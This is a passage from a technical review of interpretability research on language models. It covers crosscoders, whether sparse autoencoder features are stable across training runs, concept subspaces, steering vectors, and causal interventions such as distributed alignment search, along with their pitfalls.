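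For the second measure, functional coherence, they set one layer's activation to zero in the crosscoder's input and recorded the average relative change in the feature's value. They repeated this for each layer, then divided the sum of the changes by the largest one. If removing one layer changed the value by 90% and removing each of the others changed it by 13%, functional coherence would be about 2. In Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged above 7, but functional coherence averaged only about 2.

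Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to learn features that span layers. Their results also fit a milder conclusion, because removing inputs tests the encoder's reading directions, while decoder vectors are writing directions. Suppose two layers had identical activations. An encoder could read a concept from the first layer alone, giving a functional coherence of 1, or average its readings from both, giving 2. The feature values and decoder vectors would be the same either way. A low score may therefore mean only that reading the same information from a second layer was redundant.

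The proposed alternative, the fmxcoder, makes two changes, one of which is layer masking. During training, masking sets each layer's input to zero with a probability of 5%, but the network must still reconstruct all eight layers. A feature that reads from only one layer therefore fails whenever that layer is masked.

The other change, tensor factorisation, builds all the encoder weights from shared parts, and does the same for the decoder weights. In the simpler of the two versions they tested, the weight for activation entry j, feature i and layer l is

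E(j, i, l) = Σ_r P(j, r) Q(i, r) R(l, r).

Each term combines a pattern over activation entries with a pattern over layers, and all features share the same set of terms. The main results use a more flexible version called a tensor ring, which multiplies small matrices instead of single numbers.

Demou and colleagues then chose the single best feature for each classification task and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. These are the averages over six tasks, including recognising news topics and programming languages.

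| Model | Single-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorisation only | Factorisation and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Factorisation raised probing F1 by roughly 10 to 30 points over a standard crosscoder and reduced reconstruction error by 25 to 50%, but left functional coherence at about 2. Adding masking to the factorised version doubled functional coherence to about 4, while F1 fell by 5 to 9 points. The improvement in probing therefore cannot come from features that depend on more layers.

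The improvement in F1 may not come from the shared structure either. For Gemma, the weights form an array of 2,304 by 16,384 by 8. The simpler factorisation can represent any such array exactly with 2,304 × 8 = 18,432 terms, and Demou and colleagues used 16,153, to match the parameter count of a standard crosscoder. That limit rules out relatively few possible arrays, yet F1 without masking rose to 79.0, nearly as high as with the tensor ring. Using fewer terms forces features to share more, and when they tried this on Pythia-410M, reconstruction and F1 got worse. Factorised weights may improve F1 because they are easier to train.

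They also asked GPT-4o mini to judge whether each feature represented a shared meaning or a surface pattern such as punctuation. The number of meaningful features rose from 405 to 3,319 in Gemma and by factors of 3 to 13 in the other models. Since every fmxcoder in this comparison had both changes, we can't tell whether factorisation or masking was responsible. A feature with a recognisable meaning could also still be a blend, such as "formal French".

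### Matching features after training

Another approach is to train a separate SAE at each layer and then match features across layers. One could pair features with similar directions, which assumes that directions drift little between layers, or features active on the same tokens, which allows any amount of drift. Lindsey and colleagues note that such matching could in theory combine duplicate features as a crosscoder does, but they expect randomness in SAE training to make this difficult in practice.

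One advantage of matching as evidence is that separately trained SAEs can learn different features. A crosscoder feature has a vector at every layer by design, so its presence across layers is partly a product of the method. But features from separate SAEs could also match because of a shared error, since absorption could produce the same "formal French" feature in both.

There seems to be no published evidence that any of these cross-layer methods learns the same features when retrained. Demou and colleagues trained each version in their main comparison only once per language model, and Barez and colleagues list the sensitivity of cross-layer transcoder circuits to choices such as training data as an open question. Ordinary SAEs often learn different features from different random seeds, so cross-layer methods may have the same problem. Crosscoders would allow an unusually demanding test,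 in which a researcher pairs the features of two runs by their vectors at one layer, then compares the paired features' vectors at the other layers, which were not used for the pairing.

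## Do repeated runs agree, and is a shared subspace enough?

Researchers have retrained ordinary SAEs many times on the same activations, changing only the seed, which sets the random initial weights. If one true set of directions exists and training finds it, every run should return that set. If two runs instead return directions 60 degrees apart for the same concept, at least one must be 30 degrees or more from the true direction.

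Disagreement is therefore a sign of error, but agreement is weaker evidence of success, as PCA's repeatable blends of French and formality showed.

### Comparing two dictionaries

Researchers compare two dictionaries by finding the best one-to-one pairing of their features and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs, usually ignoring signs. This is the same kind of score as the MCC that Joshi and colleagues reported.

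Such a score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The true directions a1 and a2 score 0.67 against the pair turned by 45 degrees, even though each turned direction mixes a1 and a2. Chance scores are lower in higher dimensions, where two random dictionaries of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.13.

A separate measure compares the codes. Once the features are paired, the overlap on a given token is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. If each run has 40 active features and they share 20, the overlap is 20/60, or 0.33.

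### The dispute over random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine runs, about 35% of a typical run's features appeared in no other run.

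Many of the unmatched features had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and inspecting that run alone would not have revealed that another run lacked it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) considered this too pessimistic in *Position*. They used TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest feature values on each token and set the rest to zero. With 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, the cosine similarity between matched features from different runs averaged 0.80. It was 0.51 for the most rarely active features and 0.96 for the most frequently active. Matched features with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated how closely their descriptions agreed, pairs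 with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. An average of 0.80 can include many features with no real counterpart, and about 17% of the pairs in Song and colleagues had a cosine below 0.58. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match and trained SAEs twice as wide, which lowered the overlap in their own tests. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. This is a fair test of what is achievable, but an SAE tuned for something else will probably agree less with its reruns.

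The two papers also differ on which SAEs are more repeatable. Song and colleagues favour TopK, whereas Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later also found ReLU SAEs more stable in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, where they trained SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in other runs. At a similar number of active features, 81% of ReLU features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, compared with 52% for TopK. However, the ReLU SAE explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

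Stability in TopK SAEs also fell as more features were active at once. The share of features that almost never reappeared rose from 5% with 32 active features to 12% with 80. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorems for sparse coding, whose guarantees weaken as the number of active concepts grows.

### Can agreement stand in for accuracy?

Song and colleagues recommend using agreement between runs as a proxy for accuracy, because the two rose together in their simulations. With 16 concepts in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97. A standard ReLU SAE scored 0.63, which is about what random directions would score in so few dimensions.

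But the simulated concepts were sparse and became active independently, so the dictionary that SAE training favors was also the correct one. If every formal text were French, as in the absorption example, runs could agree perfectly on a1 + a2, even though that is not the direction for formality.

Agreement between runs can also understate recovery. In another simulation, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 features for 80 concepts. The learned features matched the true directions at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. When an SAE has more features than there are concepts, several learned directions can fit the same concept about equally well, and different runs learn different ones. Recovery requires the true directions to appear in every run, but the rest of the dictionary can vary.

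### The same dictionary with different codes

Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still assign different features to the same text. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data return approximately the same dictionary and the same codes, up to order and sign. They describe this as a prerequisite for recovering any true set of concepts.

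Their Theorem 3.2 shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee that runs agree on which features are active. A small example of the construction has four directions in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), and the unit vectors along (2, 1) and (1, 2). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two and also 0.745 times the sum of the other two. Both codes use two features and reconstruct the activation exactly, so two runs could learn this dictionary and share no active features for (1, 1).

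The general proof places all the directions in a subspace with only as many dimensions as there are active features. A dictionary trained on real activations spans far more dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that identical dictionaries can have different codes, but not how often this happens in practice.

The restricted isometry property would rule the problem out, but nobody can check it for every combination of thousands of directions. Nelson and colleagues check only combinations that occur. They take the features active on either of two random tokens and require any weighted sum of their directions to have nearly the same length as the vector of weights. By Theorem 3.6, if two SAEs meet this condition and reconstruct almost every activation with a small error, their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same. The discrepancy goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

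The theorem also needs varied data. Any two features must sometimes occur apart, so the theorem does not cover data in which every formal text is French. The values of the active features must also vary enough. When Nelson and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original version of this last condition was too weak, so they strengthened it and repaired the proof.

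To test whether the theory helps in practice, they first allowed negative feature values in a TopK SAE, then added a penalty for violating the approximate isometry condition, and finally replaced the encoder with one that refines the code over five steps. The synthetic data in this table combine 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with independent values for each concept. The Pythia-160M activations also have 768 dimensions, and each SAE has 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time.

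| Version | Dictionary similarity, synthetic | Dictionary similarity, Pythia | Overlap of active features, Pythia | Reconstruction error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK baseline | 0.606 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.935 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.933 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.999 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On the synthetic data, repeated runs of the full method agree almost perfectly. Most of the gain in dictionary similarity came from allowing features to take negative values. The simulated concepts took both positive and negative values, and a TopK SAE can represent such a concept only by learning two opposite directions, so it would have needed 8,192 features but had only 4,096. The five-step encoder mattered more for the codes, raising the overlap of active features from 0.49 to 0.997.

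On Pythia, the full method was slightly less repeatable than the baseline, despite having the lowest reconstruction error. Its overlap of 0.375 means two runs shared about 22 of their 40 active features on a typical token. The version that allowed only negative values shared about 31.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because a more flexible encoder can fit the activations better and still reach a different solution in each run. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.6, which guarantees agreement only as the error approaches zero. An error of 0.148 on activations scaled to length 1 is far from zero.

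As the theory predicts, the isometry penalty raised the overlap of the codes on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.472 when a separate search algorithm chose them. But when the SAE's own encoder chose them, the penalty lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.526. Improving the dictionary is therefore of limited use if the encoder can't find the codes.

Greater stability did not make the SAEs more useful on SAEBench either. All four versions scored between 90.6% and 90.9% when a classifier had to recognise a category from a few features. The most repeatable version came last on three of the four tests, though mostly by small margins. The baseline scored 0.381 on removing spurious correlations from a classifier, and the full method scored 0.293.

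### Does more data help?

If runs differ because they have seen too little text, training on more should make them agree. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million, using the same strict definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. These are the shares of features with a match in the reference SAE for Gemma 2 2B.

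| Training activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

More data clearly helps. Reconstruction, by contrast, was already close to the reference at 5 million activations, so a researcher who watched only that number could stop training long before the features had settled. (BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of on each one.)

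These figures may overstate how well independent runs agree, because the runs probably shared a seed. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both dictionaries, such as feature 2782 matched with feature 2782. This would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights.

Their Theorem 1 proves that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data eventually learns the same features as one trained on all of it. But the proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions have the same features. The second assumption is identifiability, so the theorem does not show that the features are identifiable. In practice, agreement seems to level off short of 100%. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell at first, then flattened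 at about 8%.

Combining runs may work better than training each one longer. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, dropped near-duplicates, kept the features most likely to reappear across runs, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained few unstable features. Because this method selects features for stability, the dictionary's stability is no extra evidence that those features are the true ones.

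### Changing the data as well as the seed

Runs on the same data can share an error caused by the data, so changing the data is a harder test. In the two-concept example, PCA gives the same first principal axis every time it is run on the same texts. That axis lies at 27 degrees when both concepts have variance 1. If the texts change so that the variance of French rises to 4, the axis moves to 7 degrees, even though a1 and a2 stay the same.

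Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ran this test on two models that turn texts into vectors. Between SAEs trained on five different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. For PCA the figure was usually zero and never above 15%. We wouldn't expect a perfect match even from an ideal method, because a concept common in one collection may be rare in another.

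They also varied the size of the SAE. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 features. This fits their theory that a small SAE learns the most common concepts and a larger one keeps them while adding rarer ones. The theory also predicts that a general concept which splits into specific ones in a medium-sized SAE should reappear in a large enough one, and Peng and colleagues found instances of this. The results are good evidence that many features are not just artifacts of a single run. The test could still miss a bias shared by all five collections, for example if the formal texts in each were French.

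Steering vectors do much worse when the data change. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computed vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat from seven types of prompt. Some prompts already included the model's answer, which either matched the behaviour or didn't. Others used instructions or examples to encourage or discourage the behaviour, and the researchers recorded the activation just before the answer.

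With a few hundred examples, resampling within one prompt type gave steering vectors with cosine similarities above 0.99, while similarities between prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Each type therefore gives an almost perfectly repeatable direction, but the directions differ, so at most one can be right. Yet none of the seven types steered clearly better than the others, and about a third of individual samples shifted the wrong way. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, adds that the types tend to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

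The vectors may share one effective direction and differ only in parts that don't affect the behaviour, or several quite different directions may produce the same behaviour. In the first case, if each vector consists of a common part and an unrelated part, a cosine of 0.07 means that the common part has about 26% of the vector's length, which could still be enough to steer with. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by averaging the seven vectors, then steering separately with the average and with what remains of each vector after removing it. If the remainders still produce the behaviour, no single direction is responsible.

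### The case for settling for a subspace

Requiring a unique direction may be a mistake, because some concepts may occupy a plane or a larger subspace. The choice of axes within that subspace is then arbitrary, and runs that produce different axes for the same subspace don't really disagree.

Suppose a network encodes the day of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. One SAE might learn a feature for each day, while another learns broader features that each cover two neighbouring days. Both can reconstruct the circle. The circle lies in a unique plane, but that plane has no unique direction for day of the week.

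Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found shapes like this in Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in a day, a colour, a temperature or an age, and the activations formed smooth curves and surfaces on which similar values lay close together. The model also appears to use these shapes, because when they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the related outputs changed smoothly. They argue that different seeds may produce different but equally valid descriptions of the same shape.

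Refusal may be another case. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, meaning that any positive combination of up to five perpendicular directions controls whether the model refuses a request. Finding one of these directions would therefore not justify calling it the only refusal direction.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that instability comes from the choice of axes. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Just over half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These unstable features mostly activated on surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments.

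The unstable features also had little effect on reconstruction and next-token prediction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature, which more than made up for their being active less often, yet this still did much less damage than removing the stable ones. But an average over ordinary text can hide a feature that matters greatly on a few tokens, and Song and colleagues call for better consistency among rare but potentially critical features.

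Individual unstable directions did not recur across runs, but they occupied much the same space. The main axes of variation among one run's unstable directions described those of another run nearly as well as the second run's own axes did. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this could arise in a simulation that put 80 concepts along generic directions in 32 dimensions and confined 20 more to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but features for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

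The subspace in GPT-2 is much less specific than that plane. Its effective dimension is 59% to 65% of the 768 available, or roughly 450 to 500. A random subspace of 480 dimensions would contain, on average, 62.5% of the squared length of any vector. Runs trained on the same activations would also tend to place their features where those activations vary most, even if the features had nothing else in common. If unstable features are different axes for the same small planes, researchers should be able to find each plane and show that it recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that this mechanism explains every unstable feature.

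### Finding the subspace

A subspace also has to be identified. As in ICA with independent groups of concepts, some assumption must determine which directions belong together, and current SAEs don't specify this. Bhalla and colleagues tested how many features are needed to reconstruct each of their curves. Across five kinds of SAE, reconstruction kept improving as features were added, well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupied. For calendar years, many features responded to a particular final digit and others to the decade.

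The training objective encourages this. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that, for a concept that needs several dimensions, the standard loss is lower with extra directions within the subspace than with a minimal set of axes. On a circle of radius 1 with two perpendicular axes, the coefficients for a point halfway between the axes have an ℓ1 norm of 1.41. Adding a third direction through that point lowers the norm to 1, and further directions do the same for other points.

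To group the features afterwards, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which ones tend to be active together or to exclude each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, this separated colours, days and temperatures better than cosine similarity between feature directions did. It also found a group related to uncertainty in scientific measurements, which nobody had been looking for. But concepts can occur together either because they are parts of one shape or because they are related in the world, as when legal texts are formal. The model removes indirect correlations but can't always distinguish these two causes. Bhalla and colleagues describe such grouping as a workaround.

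Some concepts are multi-dimensional, but this doesn't imply that all are. The features that reappear in nearly every run, and those that Peng and colleagues could match across sizes and datasets, are individual directions. We therefore have to check for each concept whether we can identify a single direction or only a subspace.

### What a subspace can and can't do

Some tasks don't depend on the choice of axes. Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span a concept's subspace. The matrix P = UUᵀ projects an activation onto the subspace, and if Q rotates the axes within it, then

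(UQ)(UQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ.

The projection Ph of an activation h onto the subspace is the same for any choice of axes within the subspace. A researcher can therefore delete whatever lies in the subspace by replacing h with h − Ph, or train a classifier on Ph, without knowing any individual direction. They can also change Wednesday into Thursday by replacing Ph with the corresponding projection from a text about Thursday.

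However, knowing the subspace is not enough to edit one concept alone if the subspace contains several. In the two-concept example, French and formality together span the entire plane, so knowing their subspace gives no information about either concept's direction. Deleting the subspace sets every activation to zero, and steering at an arbitrary angle within it changes both concepts, as adding (1.13, 0.57) did. A plane for days of the week is useful because people want to treat the days as one concept, but they often want to change a text's language without changing its formality.

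A label such as "formal legal wording" may accurately describe a feature in one run but match no feature in the next, so findings about numbered features don't carry over to a retrained SAE. A plausible description is weak evidence that a feature is stable. SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable features, yet many of their features still received high interpretability scores. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report stability across seeds and to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

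Steering also becomes harder to predict. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the difference between a text's activation and that of a version expressing the desired concept as the ideal steering direction for that text. Any practical steering vector will deviate from this direction. A researcher who knows the ideal direction can measure the size of the deviation but can't determine which concepts it consists of, because different mixtures of overlapping concepts can add up to the same vector.

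In the earlier example with technical texts, the vector (1.6, 0.8) could be a mixture of French and formal or of French and technical. A deviation may strengthen the target concept under one mixture and a competitor under the other. Gao and colleagues argue that this is why the same vector can work on one text and fail on another, and their experiments on 100 concepts fit that account. On this view, the outcome for any one text stays uncertain even when the steering vector points in almost exactly the right direction.

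## Is the recovered direction the one the model uses?

None of the four assumptions involves the model's output. If someone replaced every layer after the ones under study, ICA or a sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations would return the same directions. A direction can therefore be unique under an assumption about the data even if the later layers don't use it. In the toy network, for example, the output depends only on 0.8 z2, so French has no effect on it.

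To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and watch its output. Some tests that sound causal don't do both. Liu and Han, for example, removed ICA components and measured the effect on separately trained classifiers, not on the language model's predictions.

### Heads that matter and heads that stay the same

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) asked whether the attention heads that drive a model's answers are also the ones that represent a concept the same way in every prompt format. Attention heads are the components of a layer that bring in information from other tokens.

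Their prompts gave a few examples of a relation and left the last one for the model to complete. They used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plurals. Each appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, on Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

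To measure causal effect, they broke the relation in a prompt, for example by changing "hot → cold" to "house → cold". They then inserted one head's average output from intact prompts and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. To measure stability, they compared a head's outputs for every pair of prompts and checked whether prompts that shared a concept produced more similar outputs, regardless of format.

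The two rankings shared no heads in their top five in any model, and at most four in their top 20. The overlap is small but larger than expected by chance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 784 heads, the two top-100 lists shared 39 heads, while two random sets of 100 would share about 13.

Opiełka and colleagues then summed the outputs of the top causal heads to make a "function vector", and those of the top stable heads to make a "concept vector". They used both vectors to steer the model on prompts that mixed two tasks, such as giving antonyms and translating into French. The table shows which token gained the most probability in Llama 3.1 70B when they steered towards the antonym of "salty".

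| Prompts used to compute the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su" (a French word fragment), +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

Across concepts and models, function vectors generally steered more strongly when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects when the formats differed. Concept vectors had very little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the task. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors can strengthen a task already present in the prompt but can't introduce one.

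These results count against treating stability as a sign that a model relies on something. Choosing heads by stability would have missed the ones with the largest effects. Opiełka and colleagues found the same when they inserted a head's output from one format into another. In Llama 3.1 70B, the five most stable heads included none of the five with the largest effects in any of the six combinations.

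But these results don't show that the model ignores its stable heads. Concept vectors did steer the model, and patching one head at a time can miss a head whose function other heads duplicate. Opiełka and colleagues propose that stable heads might detect a task that the causal heads carry out, or serve as a backup. The experiment also selected whole heads instead of directions, so it doesn't test the theorems about changing variances or invariant predictors.

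Function vectors for the same concept can share a concept part and still be nearly perpendicular across formats. This weakens one piece of evidence from Opiełka and colleagues, who found such vectors nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice formats and take this as evidence that they mix the concept with the format. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though most pairs came from different concepts. About 90% of a vector's squared length was therefore common to its format. If the other 10% represented the concept identically in both formats, and the format parts were perpendicular, the cosine between formats would be only 0.1. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would show whether such a shared part exists. Some information does seem to transfer between formats, because inserting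 a head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones raised the probability of the right answer by up to 23 points on average.

The best steering settings multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, which may put the model into states that no prompt would produce.

### Swapping a value between two texts

A more controlled test takes the concept's value from a second text. Researchers run the model on a source text and a target text, then replace the target's value along a unit vector v with the source's:

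h_new = h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target)v.

This is an interchange intervention. If v represents formality, the model should now respond to the target as if it were as formal as the source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the output matches that prediction.

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the direction or subspace that gives the best results. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a general form of DAS that multiplies the activation by an invertible matrix, swaps some of the resulting coordinates and then undoes the multiplication. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix until the swaps have the predicted effects, while the model's weights stay fixed.

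DAS thus selects directions by their effect on the output, which none of the four assumptions does. In the toy network with output 0.8 z2, if the pairs of texts differ in both concepts, only swapping along v = (0, 1) always transfers the source's output. The output depends only on the activation's component along v, whereas the network writes formality along a2 = (0.6, 0.8). If the pairs differ only in formality, swapping along a2 works equally well, because it replaces the target's whole activation with the source's. The result therefore depends on which pairs the researcher supplies, as it does for steering vectors computed from contrastive pairs.

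### A swap that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can succeed along a direction that plays no part in the model's normal computation. Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), and y = 2h2 + h3.

The output ignores h1. The unit h2 would affect the output but is always zero, so h3 does all the work.

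With x = 1 as the target and x = 5 as the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their values along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 differ by 4/√2. Swapping along v adds that multiple of v to the target's activation, which becomes (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the predicted effect, although v has no component along h3. The difference between the inputs came from the ignored unit, h1, and reached the output through the inactive unit, h2.

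They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that name two people and then have one hand something to the other. If the two are Mary and John, and John is the giver, the right next word is "Mary". DAS found a direction among the hidden neurons of a feedforward block that seemed to encode the order of the names. Swapping along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. The reduction was only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output, and swapping all of the block's neurons slightly increased the preference. They also found such directions after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

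In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "illusion". They argued that activations naturally vary along directions the output ignores, so a faithful direction may also have a part that the output ignores. When they applied the removal test to h3 in the toy network, the swap kept only 20% of its effect, and the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

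That figure comes from using the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the swap gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues, however, say that rescaling would make the loss larger. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, more than h3 does. The removal test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which has a single output. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs.

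Wu and colleagues also noted that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection by pointing out that several components, each shifting the preference by half, could together change the answer.

Both sides accept the algebra, so they disagree partly about what counts as an illusion. Makelov and colleagues concede that, in the toy network, rotating the hidden units would make the misleading direction look like the faithful one. Claiming that the network uses h3 therefore assumes that individual units are meaningful. Still, no input produces the activation (3, 2, 1), so the swap shows what the network would do in a state it never enters. The problem was much milder in the activations between layers, which most of the theory here is about. A direction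 DAS found there reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing it on average, and still reduced it by 127.5% after the removal.

### Activations that no text produces

Grant and colleagues found that interventions commonly push activations outside their natural range. Steering with differences of averages, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and a variant of DAS all did this. This departure doesn't undermine a claim about the output if it has no effect on the later layers. But it can also activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. In one of their examples, adding the difference between two classes' average activations changes the network's decision entirely through a unit that is zero on every natural input.

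Their partial remedy adds a penalty to DAS for moving an activation away from natural ones that have the intended concept values. It reduced the discrepancy in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy, but they caution that a small discrepancy doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

Liu and Chen (2026) confirmed in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that this caution is justified. They added hidden pathways to four pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters and made sure each pathway stayed inactive on all test prompts. They could then repeat an intervention with the pathways switched off to see whether its success depended on them.

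On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", DAS found the added hidden pathways very easily. When these pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, they accounted for most of the decision in 81 to 100% of DAS's successes. The altered activation's distance from its natural neighbours did not reveal these cases. On this task, the altered activations tended to be closer to natural ones when DAS succeeded through a hidden pathway than when it succeeded without one.

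A better test restricted later neurons to the values they take on ordinary prompts with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test worked well on those pathways, but poorly on the three larger models when each neuron stayed in its usual range and only the combination of values was unusual.

Liu and Chen built their pathways to have strong effects, so the high percentages don't measure how often such pathways occur in real models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on subject–verb agreement when they barred DAS from using the main causal direction. Their test could have missed pathways that work through unusual combinations of neuron activations, so we can't tell from these figures how common the problem is.

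### How flexible may the map be?

DAS normally assumes that a linear map separates the concepts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any invertible function can replace the matrix, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. Without the linear restriction, a perfect match is therefore almost no evidence that the network uses that algorithm. The main conditions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, at each layer, every possible output can be produced by some activation. The function can then recover the input, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and select an activation that produces it.

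The problem appears in practice too. On the task with Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to reach 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that one can learn a suitable flexible map from limited data, but these accuracies were measured on examples held out of training.

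A causal test therefore still needs a structural assumption. An effect on the output doesn't identify concepts if the map can be any function, just as independence doesn't identify them if the mixing can be any function. High accuracy with a linear map is better evidence, but how much better depends on whether the model encodes the concept linearly.

### Changing one feature without changing others

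A direction may affect the output and still be a poor way to control a concept if moving along it also changes other concepts. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to prevent this by making features almost perpendicular. In their theory, each concept is read along the same direction that is used to write it. In the two-concept example, this adds 0.6 times the formality value to the reading for French.

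They prove that the average error in the output after changing one feature is at most the sum of two terms. One measures how badly this readout already performs, and the other grows with the squared overlaps between features. Smaller overlaps therefore give a better guarantee, but there is a limit to how small they can be. For 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a feature's squared overlaps with all the others must sum to at least 27.4 on average. Raising one feature by 1 would therefore change the other readings by amounts whose squares sum to at least 27 on average, compared with 1 for the intended change. If the 27 were spread evenly, each reading would change by only about 0.02, and an SAE that keeps just the 20 largest values would discard most of these changes.

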